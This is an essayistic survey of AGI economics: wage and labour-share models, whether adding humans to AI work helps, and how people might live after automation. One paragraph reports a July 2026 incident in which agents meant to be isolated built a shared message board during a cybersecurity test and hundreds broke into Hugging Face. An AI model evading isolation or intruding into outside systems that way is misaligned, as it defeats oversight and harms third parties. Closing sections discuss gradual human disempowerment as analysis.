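This is Hendrickson's rule again, but it also explains the price of AI time. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling all the work doubles output. A therefore settles at a fixed positive value however much compute there is, and so do wages. Before AI could make wine, more compute meant more bread, which made each unit of wine more valuable and raised winemakers' pay. Once AI can make wine, more compute adds to output without changing what a person contributes.

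### An even lead and an uneven one

With bread and wine, A is 1 / (2√(α₁α₂)), where α₁ and α₂ are the compute needed to make a unit of bread and a unit of wine. If both are 1, A is 0.5, so bakers and winemakers each earn 0.5.

If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient at both, replacing a person takes a hundredth of a unit of compute, but each unit produces a hundred times as much, so A is 50. The wage is 50 × 0.01, which is still 0.5.

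If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient only at baking bread, A rises to 5. Each baker then saves a hundredth of a unit of compute and earns 0.05, while each winemaker still saves a whole unit and earns 5.

So in this model, wages depend on how uneven AI's lead over people is across jobs, not on how large it is. An AI a million times better at both jobs would leave everyone's pay at 0.5. An AI that was far better at just one job, such as baking, would make some people much poorer and others much richer, unless the bakers could learn to make wine. These wages are measured in goods, not money. Whether 0.5 is enough to live on is a separate question that depends partly on scarce land and energy.

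The ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. Suppose listeners value an hour of live singing at 0.3, and reproducing it would take one unit of compute that could produce 0.5 elsewhere. Nobody would use the compute for singing, so singers would keep their jobs, but only because the work pays too little to be worth automating. If listeners came to value an hour at more than 0.5, owners of compute would start selling singing too, which would hold the wage at 0.5.

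Wages can keep rising if the model is extended to include scientific research, because the stock of knowledge multiplies everything the economy produces, including what people contribute. Restrepo's formulas imply that if compute grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), knowledge grows by 15% a year and output by 45%. Wages would also grow by 15% a year, while shrinking as a share of output. But this assumes new knowledge raises the productivity of people and computers by the same proportion, which is doubtful if much of that knowledge is about how to design better computers.

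### The labour share

In Restrepo's model, if workers are measured by the compute needed to replace them, labour's share of income can't exceed workers' share of the combined total for workers and computers. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁷ each, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second, about 800,000 times his figure of roughly 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If compute doubled every year, it would match people in about 20 years, and the labour share could then be at most half. After about 26 years, it could be at most 1%. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would leave people with less than a billionth of a billionth of income. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Fortune's account of the model (Lichtenberg, 2026), gives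 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains, but in Restrepo's estimate that is the upper figure for one brain.

These dates are very uncertain. They depend on how much compute an AI needs to do a person's work, which may be far less than the brain uses. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) note that a computer can do a simple sum in one operation, while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions.

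The calculation also applies only once computers can do all bottleneck work. The bread and wine economy shows how much this matters:

| Stage | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make both goods, without AI | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI makes bread, only people can make wine | 10,000 | 50 | 50% |
| AI can make both | 500,050 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

In the middle stage, labour would keep half of all income even if compute grew another millionfold. It would lose that half only when AI learned to make wine.

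From the first stage to the second, the labour share halves while wages rise a hundredfold. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find a milder version of this pattern in real economies. They estimate that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that the share is still above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In their model, a falling share goes with falling wages below that level, so their estimates provide little evidence about what happens as the share approaches zero.

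In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing as he assumes. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. They also argue that some abilities may need enormous amounts of compute, and cite the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI scored 16% and people averaged 62%. That example is out of date, because later models have done far better. Slower growth in compute would delay the fall in the labour share but would not prevent it.

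### Would workers be better off than before?

Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers poorer as a group. With constant returns, a representative 1% of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people did before it existed, and produce as much per person as workers did then. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. But competitive markets already make output as high as it can be, so average wages must be at least as high as they were without AI.

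The argument is valid, but it compares the AI economy with one that has no computers at all. Thompson and colleagues object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. In the table, wages are the same in the first and last stages, which is consistent with Restrepo's argument, but a winemaker who starts in the middle stage loses 99% of their pay. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

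Restrepo's own account of the transition supports this objection. The wage for a skill drops suddenly, when AI becomes able to do the last type of work that needs it, if the pace of the transition depends on finding new methods, but wages change gradually if a shortage of compute limits the pace. For example, suppose developers already knew how to make wine with AI, but each unit of wine took 10,000 units of compute. Winemakers' pay would rise as compute grew, reach 50 when there were a million units of compute, and stay there. It would fall only if someone found a more efficient method.

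The zone without AI also needs land, materials and tools. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy. Benzell doubts that enough would be left. In his example, people go to the forest for wood and find that it has already been taken for AI. He also points out that investors may stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because investing in AI is more profitable. Restrepo's model can't represent this, since compute is its only form of capital. Even so, Benzell sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin sees an 80% chance.

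### If returns are not constant

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. Materials that AI can't make, such as rare-earth minerals, would have the same effect as scarce land in Barnett's equation. As compute grew, A would fall, and so would wages. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which owners of minerals receive a tenth of all income. Wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years they no longer exceeded the earnings of machines, even though there were always some tasks that only people could do.

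Returns could also increase with company size. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model companies as teams whose members have different skills. Large human teams lose time to meetings and misunderstandings, so beyond a certain size each extra person lowers output per head. AI agents might coordinate well enough that bigger teams are always more productive, in which case the cost of making goods could keep falling as teams grew.

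In their example, six coders, six writers and two coordinators work together. When AI about as capable as the average person arrives, everyone keeps their job, but the coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. In another version, people refuse to work for less than 1, and AI gradually gets better at coordinating. Once companies staffed only by AI become cheaper than those staffed only by people, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. A small improvement in AI's ability to coordinate, which people also have, can therefore end their employment suddenly. This can't happen in Restrepo's model, partly because his workers accept any wage.

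### When people want a human

Some work may have no compute equivalent. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value for the human struggle and achievement in it. An AI that played football perfectly would be making a different product. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin replied that he could easily imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell thought a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

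This is an objection to Restrepo's first premise, but Thompson and colleagues think most of his conclusions would still hold. The economy can still grow without limit if AI does enough of the other work. In his slides, Restrepo doubts that anything people value for cultural reasons could be a bottleneck. He argues that even if everyone came to regard some form of art as infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing wages from it.

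He is probably right about work that one person can do for a huge audience, but less convincing about work that people do for one customer at a time. If the owners of compute always spent 5% of their income on human carers, teachers and hairdressers, the labour share could not fall below 5%, and those workers' pay would grow as fast as the economy.

### Wages that collapse before the last job goes

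Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result from similar assumptions. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much compute each one needs. At any time, machines can do every task below some threshold, while people can do all of them. People earn more than machines as long as:

share of tasks automated < K / (K + L)

K is the amount of capital (machines of all kinds) and L is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the limit is 10/11, or about 91%. In a simulation with these numbers, wages rose until machines could do about 80% of tasks, then fell by about 85% before automation reached the limit. Only people could do the remaining 9% of tasks, but so many had crowded into them that workers were no longer scarce there.

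Korinek and Suh also simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
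| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because investment eventually provides enough capital to do the automated tasks, which makes the tasks that need people valuable again. Whether wages rise or fall along the way depends on whether capital grows faster than automation spreads.

In both models, people end up earning what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Korinek and Suh assume that a machine matches a person equally well at every automated task, so everyone earns the same. Restrepo lets the amount of compute needed to replace a person vary between tasks, so some people can earn much more than others. His conclusion sounds more hopeful mainly because he compares the outcome with an economy without AI, while Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines already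 doing about 61% of tasks. Their comparison is more relevant to someone with a job today.

### What the equation leaves out

Restrepo assumes that people can do all work, though perhaps much more slowly than AI. A superintelligence that differed from people in kind would do some work that no human could do. This alone would not necessarily lower wages, and it could raise them if it made people's own work more valuable. If only AI could make wine, bakers would still earn 0.5, and if AI then became a hundred times more efficient at making it, they would earn 5.

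But an AI's unique work could also make human work unnecessary. If an AI invented a treatment that completely prevented a disease, nobody would pay nurses to care for patients with it. The model excludes this because it assumes that more of any type of work always increases output. The nurses could move to other work only if they had skills that people still wanted.

The equation X = L + Q / α also adds each person's labour at full value and subtracts nothing for the cost of having that person there. Fradkin asked what a human would do at an automated chip factory and added, "They're going to need to be fed." If a worker adds 0.5 to output but the factory has to spend 0.6 on safety barriers, lighting and checking for mistakes, the worker's marginal product after these costs is negative, and the factory would lose money by hiring them even if they asked for no pay.

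Costs like these can also mean that an even lead no longer leaves pay unchanged. Suppose an AI must keep 0.005 units of compute idle while it waits for each unit of a person's work. When A is 0.5, the delay costs almost nothing. When AI is a hundred times more efficient at everything, A is 50 and the delay costs 0.25, half the value of the person's work. When AI is a thousand times more efficient, the delay costs 2.5, five times the value of the work.

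## When does adding a person to an AI system stop helping?

People stop contributing to an AI's work when the AI does as well alone as it does with their help. Genewein and colleagues call this "human obsolescence". Using it to define superintelligence would set a very strict standard, because even an extremely capable system would not qualify if people equipped with AI could still improve on what AI does alone. They set this definition aside partly because someone would still have to direct the AI.

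It is still the right test for an employer who already has the AI and wants to know what a person would add. Adding a person can make the results worse.

### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer described the problem in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole product. As with compounding errors, the chances of success multiply. Suppose an AI succeeds at each of n steps with probability q, a person would succeed at one of them with probability h, and the finished job is worth V. Giving that step to the person changes the expected value of the job by:

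V × q^(n−1) × (h − q)

Suppose a job has 100 steps and is worth $1 million only if every step succeeds. An AI that gets each step right 99.99% of the time produces an expected $990,000 alone. If a person who succeeds 99% of the time does one of the steps instead, the expected value falls by about $9,800. The compute this saves might cost a dollar, so the employer would lose money even if the person worked for free. The person can do the step and nearly always gets it right, so a difference of degree is enough to make their contribution negative.

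The same person would have helped a worse AI. An AI that got each step right 95% of the time would finish the job less than 1% of the time, and the person would add about $250. Their contribution reaches zero when the AI gets 99% of steps right, and is negative above that.

By the same formula, a person can also add a lot of value. If the AI is 99.99% reliable on each of 99 steps but only 90% reliable on the last one, a person who does that step with 99% reliability adds about $89,000. The person adds more as the AI gets better at the other steps. An AI with uneven abilities could therefore make a few people very valuable until it improves at the steps they do.

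People also take time. If a job has 100 steps, and the AI needs a second for each of its steps while the person needs an hour for their one, the job takes 37 times as long as it would with the AI alone. The AI can work on other jobs while it waits, so the delay matters most when the result is urgent, as in defending a network against an attack. Someone also has to explain the task to the person. If that means reading 200 pages about the earlier steps, at two minutes a page, the person spends nearly seven hours before they start, which costs more than $330 at $50 an hour.

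### When a less accurate person still helps

The $9,800 loss arises because one mistake spoils everyone else's work. If the work is separable, a mistake spoils only the part that contains it. For example, someone who translates one of a hundred unrelated letters can ruin only that letter. The reports and repairs in the comparative advantage example were separable, which is why a slow worker could still add something.

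A person can also check the AI's finished work. Suppose the AI gets a share e of its answers wrong. The checker corrects a share c of the wrong answers but mistakenly spoils a share s of the right ones. Checking improves accuracy if:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a person checking an AI's answers corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the checker corrects five answers in every hundred and spoils about two. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the checker corrects one answer in every two hundred and spoils about four. Once the AI's error rate drops below about 4%, the checker does more harm than good, even though they are as skilled as before. They would remain useful if something stopped them from spoiling right answers. In mathematics, for example, the proof-checking software Lean can test a correction before anyone accepts it.

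A less accurate person can also help by making different mistakes. Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 5 percentage points and a person's miss by 10. A simple average of the two would be worse than the AI's forecast alone. But if their errors are unrelated, giving the person's forecast a weight of one-fifth reduces the typical miss to about 4.5 points. When neither forecaster leans consistently high or low, the person's forecast deserves some weight as long as:

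correlation between their errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error

The right-hand side is 0.5 here, so a person whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's would add nothing. Language models learn from human writing and may share many human mistakes. As the AI's typical error shrinks, the person's errors have to be less correlated with the AI's for the person's opinion to be worth including.

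### Twenty years of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov tied 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in the first "advanced chess" event, in which each player consults a computer. In 2005, amateurs who were expert at using chess software won a tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters.

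In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. The Washington Times (2016) quoted the new world correspondence champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, who said success depended on having the time and patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes one of his own games, in which the programs of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead in an endgame that was certain to be drawn. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, which was too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate.

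Edwards thinks everything changed in correspondence chess when programs began to use neural networks, about two years before he wrote. He won the world final that ran from 2020 to 2022, in which 119 of the 136 games were drawn. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) says that player seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, and counts only one ordinary win among the remaining 120. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed, and one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread about the next final, one participant guessed that the only win might come from somebody miscopying a program's move.

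These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because even a good human idea may not be enough to win when both sides play almost perfectly. A better test is to pit teams against programs playing alone. In one such tournament in 2017, a program came first and the best team came third. Readers debated the question under Aaronson's poem *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*. Aaronson thought that AI alone already played chess better than AI with human help. One reader replied that the best programs have different strengths, so a person who knows them well can judge which to trust when they disagree. Another pointed out that someone who only copies a program's moves plays worse than the program, because people sometimes click on the wrong square.

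Adding a person therefore kept helping chess computers for about two decades after one beat the world champion. That is encouraging, but the period may be shorter in other fields. Early chess programs chose moves by a kind of search that people hardly use, so they made very different mistakes from people. An AI trained on human work may make mistakes more like people's, which would leave less for people to correct.

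### Experiments with people and AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Losses were typical in tasks that involved choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, though few of the experiments covered them.

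The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, adding a person will worsen results on more tasks as AI overtakes people, unless people get better at knowing when to defer to it.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. The paper concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

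The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) blames the design of the tools. When the diagnosis from a system called CheXpert differed from a radiologist's, she could only choose between the two. She and a system built for collaboration might have reached a third diagnosis that neither had considered. This is plausible, but being able to discuss a case is not always enough. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4, which can answer questions and explain its answers, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

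Dividing up the cases has worked better. In a Swedish breast-screening trial (Hernström et al., 2025), AI sorted X-rays by risk and sent most of them to one radiologist instead of two. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist helped.

People still contribute a good deal in software, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. If AI eliminated that third and left the rest unchanged, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast.

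He also argues that AI agents are still too unreliable to leave alone with important work. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability affects how much human help an agent needs. If an agent with 70% accuracy always fails at the same tasks, a person can take over those tasks and leave the rest to the agent, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything it does.

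### Getting AI agents to work together

*Organizing Intelligence* suggests that a person's most durable contribution might be to help AI agents work together. In their model of companies, Imas and colleagues separate competence, such as skill at coding or writing, from coordination. Greater competence raises output per worker in a team of any size. Better coordination lets a team grow larger before extra members lower its output per head. In their main example, if k is the team's average coordination, the best size is:

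1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

When k is 0.75, the figure for the paper's human coders, the best team size is six. It rises to between 16 and 17 when k is 0.9, and to 174 when k is 0.99. When k is above 1, a bigger team is always more productive per head. The paper calls AI past this threshold "supercooperative".

Which people remain useful depends on which ability AI gains. Suppose AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinates only as well as an average person. The human coordinators, who are the worst at both tasks, earn more than the coders and writers (0.48 versus 0.39) because they can make teams of very productive AIs work better. Everyone still earns far less than before AI arrived. If AI instead passes the coordination threshold while its other skills stay modest, all the coders and writers keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs. When AI surpasses people at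 everything, the coordinators have no work, while the coders and writers still have some in a small market. Imas and colleagues warn that this describes AI that has only just reached that level.

Their formula also implies that one person can make every member of a large team slightly less productive. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI copies with a coordination score of 1.04 and replaces one with a human coordinator who scores 0.97. The team's average score falls by only 0.00007, but the total loss is about half of what one copy produces. In a team of a million, the loss is nearly one copy's entire output. These figures exclude any difference in coding or writing skill.

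AI agents do not yet coordinate well. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. In an accompanying essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI will transform the economy when it crosses thresholds in both coordination and skill. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

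Imas and colleagues also count an incident from July 2026 as a failure of coordination. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, improvised a message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents failed to do the task they had been set, but hundreds of them organised a difficult operation that nobody had assigned, which suggests that AI may be closer to coordinating well than the test scores imply.

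Developers could try to make AI better at working with people. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recommend this for AI research, from generating ideas to running experiments. They think it is safer and more achievable than having AI improve itself alone. However, an AI that learns to explain its work and divide tasks may also become better at working with other AIs. The model of Imas and colleagues uses a single coordination score for working with people and working with other AIs.

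### Steering and checking

Narayanan's keynote describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone. He hopes the people will win, a result he calls "co-superintelligence". He thinks a lack of learning and tools limits human performance at most tasks more than biology does. Someone from the ancient past would think people today were superintelligent, though our brains are no better than theirs. AI is another tool, so people who use it become more capable whenever it improves.

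That is true, but it doesn't show people will win. If they add nothing to the AI, people with AI will improve at the same rate as AI alone. The two will tie, and employers will choose whichever is cheaper. To win, people need to contribute something the AI lacks.

Narayanan thinks human work will shift toward judgement. AI is best at tasks where success is easy to verify, so he expects people to spend less time building things and more time evaluating them and deciding what to build. He compares this to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines, whose crews steer and navigate instead of rowing. He also points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed fairly stable, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them.

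These figures show that people have remained useful so far, but the number of horses also rose for decades before it fell. Evaluation could be partly automated too, since AI models needed only hours to find problems in a proof that a mathematician had been reading for months. Narayanan accepts that co-superintelligence may become impossible in the distant future, but thinks it is much too early to give up on it.

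Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, expects human checking of AI's work to become scarce. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarises his working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AI can produce complex work for almost nothing, but biology limits how fast people can check it. Catalini recommends that people set the goals, machines do the work and human experts certify the results. He worries that companies will skip the last step, because they keep the savings while everybody shares the risk. They may also stop hiring beginners, which would leave fewer experts to check the work later.

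Human checking isn't valuable just because experts are scarce. An expert who introduces more errors than they correct isn't worth hiring. AI can also check other AI's work, and Catalini's advice allows for this. According to MIT Sloan, professional success in many industries will depend on the ability to steer AI and verify its outputs, not on the ability to verify them manually. People would then be useful as long as they improved on AI's own checks, as in the obsolescence test.

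### Saying what people want and taking responsibility

Genewein and colleagues are right that AI can't produce what people want unless it has some way to find out what that is. But this makes people necessary as customers, not as paid workers, in the same way that a waiter needs diners to say what they want.

People will always beat machines at one task named in Aaronson's poem, working out what they themselves would do or say. An AI might get this right 95% of the time, but each person gets it right every time, by doing it. Companies pay for such information but don't need much of it. By asking a thousand randomly chosen customers which of two chairs they prefer, a manufacturer can estimate the split to within about three percentage points, whether it has a hundred thousand customers or a billion.

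The need for someone to take responsibility could also create work for people. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) calls an AI autonomous if it can complete a task without any human act. If every task needs a person to exercise judgement, accept liability or do something physical, human time becomes the bottleneck once compute is plentiful. In his model, all income then goes to workers, and wages become more equal because nearly free AI does most of the difficult thinking.

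Garicano argues that people would share the fate of horses only if three conditions held at once:

1. AI is autonomous.
2. There is more compute than there are tasks for it.
3. Turning a messy human need into a well-defined task costs too much for companies to keep creating new tasks.

Suppose AI's work on a task is worth $90 and defining the task costs $60. Companies keep creating tasks until compute is scarce and earns $30 per task, so people whose work saves compute earn something too. If defining the task costs $95, companies stop creating tasks and spare compute becomes worthless. People who know less than the AI then lose their jobs, and the only people who keep theirs are those who can solve problems the AI can't. This argument corrects the idea that capable AI must make people redundant, but it shows only that wages can stay above zero, not that anyone could live on them.

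Garicano's main example is radiology. AI models were outperforming radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record levels. He attributes this to the variety of real cases and to liability, which keep a person involved in each case. Better AI could learn to handle the variety, but it can't remove a legal requirement for a doctor's signature.

Such a requirement creates paid work even if the doctor never improves a diagnosis, but it protects patients only if the doctor can notice mistakes or pay for them. If one report in a thousand causes $1 million of harm, each signature carries an expected cost of $1,000. Few doctors could pay $1 million themselves, but an insurer could. Catalini expects companies to sell guarantees against such losses, which MIT Sloan calls "liability-as-a-service". Most of the income from bearing risk would then go to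 people who own capital, because they can cover the losses.

People may also want humans in charge for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Narayanan thinks that AI owning and running companies would be terrible for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI did what people intended. Voters who agreed could require human directors, judges and inspectors, even if the results were slower or less accurate. In the 100-step job, requiring a person to do one step would cost about $9,800 each time, and that person would be paid because voters required a human rather than because they improved the result.

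## What would people live on if their work were no longer wanted?

Rules that require a human judge or inspector could keep some people in paid work, but probably not most. People without work can still take part in the economy, though. Pensioners, for example, sell no labour but still buy food, hire plumbers and collect rent and dividends. People whose skills nobody wanted could sell services that buyers prefer to get from a human, live on property or public support, trade with one another, or change themselves enough to compete again.

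### Selling human contact

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects work to move into a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. His examples include nursing, teaching, childcare, hospitality and crafts. He also cites Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés but is now hiring more baristas for each one. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats had led more customers to stay.

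Imas expects people to spend more on services if AI makes them richer, and he bases this forecast on what happened to farming. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Machines made food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied those things. The richest fifth of American households now spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much higher for services such as restaurants, entertainment and education.

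He also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print described as human-made, but only 21% to one described as AI-generated. So people care who made something, but these bidders relied on the descriptions, and a machine-made print falsely labelled as human-made might have sold just as well. Sellers can charge extra for human-made goods only if buyers can check that a person made them, which is easier with a barista's coffee than with a print.

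In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell says that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. But he objects that people today spend almost nothing on performers, even though they are hundreds of times richer than people were then. He attributes this mostly to inventors, who keep giving people other things to buy. Imas replies that performers are a poor guide because care, education and hospitality are far larger sectors. These sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

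That figure doesn't measure how much people want a human to do the work. Most patients can get an injection only from a person, so nobody knows how many want the nurse and how many want only the injection. Many shoppers already prefer a self-checkout to a cashier. Trammell's objection is also incomplete, because recordings replaced most live musicians without replacing teachers or carers. The size of the relational sector will remain uncertain until machines can offer a good alternative.

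Even a strong preference for humans might not pay well. Suppose wages are now 60% of all income. If the economy grows by a factor of g and customers spend a share s of their income on human work, total pay is higher than today only if:

s × g > 0.6

If the economy grows tenfold and customers spend 5% of their income this way, workers as a group earn about a sixth less than now. If it grows twentyfold, they earn two-thirds more. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, and claims only that it will remain substantial. He is less hopeful about poor countries that live by making standard goods for rich ones.

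Jobs in which customers pay for the person rather than the quality of the work could survive a gap of either degree or kind. But an AI has no obvious reason to prefer a human barista, so the customers would have to be people with money. If most wages had disappeared, that money would have to come from property or the state.

### Living on property and public support

Barnett and colleagues compare a fully automated future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens there receive minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. All of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with AI in place of the migrants. If the US economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

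Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth from automation because rich countries have shared wealth before. Public social spending there has risen from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today, although many rich people would have preferred lower taxes.

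Qatar is a less reassuring example than intended. Its migrants also live in a very rich country, but most of the welfare benefits are only for citizens. People would be in the citizens' position only while they controlled the government. Welfare states also grew when governments needed healthy, educated workers. An online essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, warns that powerful people will have less reason to care about everyone else once they no longer need other people's labour.

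Private property is a safer source of income for those who have it, but many people have none. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If share prices rose tenfold, a $10,000 investment would grow to $100,000, but people with no investments would gain nothing from the rise.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become roughly as unequal as the ownership of whatever capital AI made valuable. For comparison, the highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

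Owning a house would give people little protection if their work were no longer wanted. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, but an ordinary house doesn't help to produce chips, robots or energy. Its land may not be worth much either, since land is cheap in some places. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

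Inequality could also keep growing. In the past, when rich people built more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. This correction stops once machines no longer need workers. Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to go on earning higher returns, partly because many fast-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. If a large fortune grew by 30% a year and a small one by 25%, the ratio between them would grow sevenfold over 50 years.

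Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour. Natural resources provide only about 5% of the world's income, so even countries rich in minerals might not gain much.

Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steep worldwide tax on capital. A country that imposed one alone would lose investment to others, and would lose it sooner if growth were faster. They imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. With returns of 5% a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year at most.

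Some think people could stay politically powerful without being economically useful, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. But that ability is an unreliable way to secure an income, because it gives rulers a reason to disarm people as well as a reason to pay them.

Dividends don't depend on the owner's intelligence, so people could also live on them whether the gap was one of degree or of kind, provided that governments and AIs respected property. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but people who relied entirely on savings or public support would find it harder to recover from losing them.

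### Would owners stay in control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI setting out to take it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this might happen. AI takes over jobs and business decisions, produces much of the culture that people consume, and runs more of the state. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes effectively irreversible.

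Owning capital might not prevent people from losing power. Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares people to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost their dominance. The best investments changed from land to factories and railways, and new companies made much of the profit. An index fund would not have solved the problem, because such funds mostly buy companies that are already large. Owners also found it hard to supervise managers who knew far more about the business.

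Suppose people own everything at first, the economy doubles repeatedly, and a fraction l of the return on their capital goes to AIs that can own property. After n doublings, people's share of all wealth is:

(1 − l/2)ⁿ

After the economy doubles ten times, people still own 95% of it if l is 1%. If l is 50%, they own less than 6%, but they are 58 times as rich because the economy is 1,024 times its original size. Millidge accepts that people could become much richer while losing most of their influence, and thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did.

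One of Millidge's readers replied that the comparison fails if AIs work faithfully for their owners. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists who wanted to get rich themselves. If every industrialist had been devoted to enriching an aristocrat, the aristocrats would have kept their share, and l in the formula would be zero.

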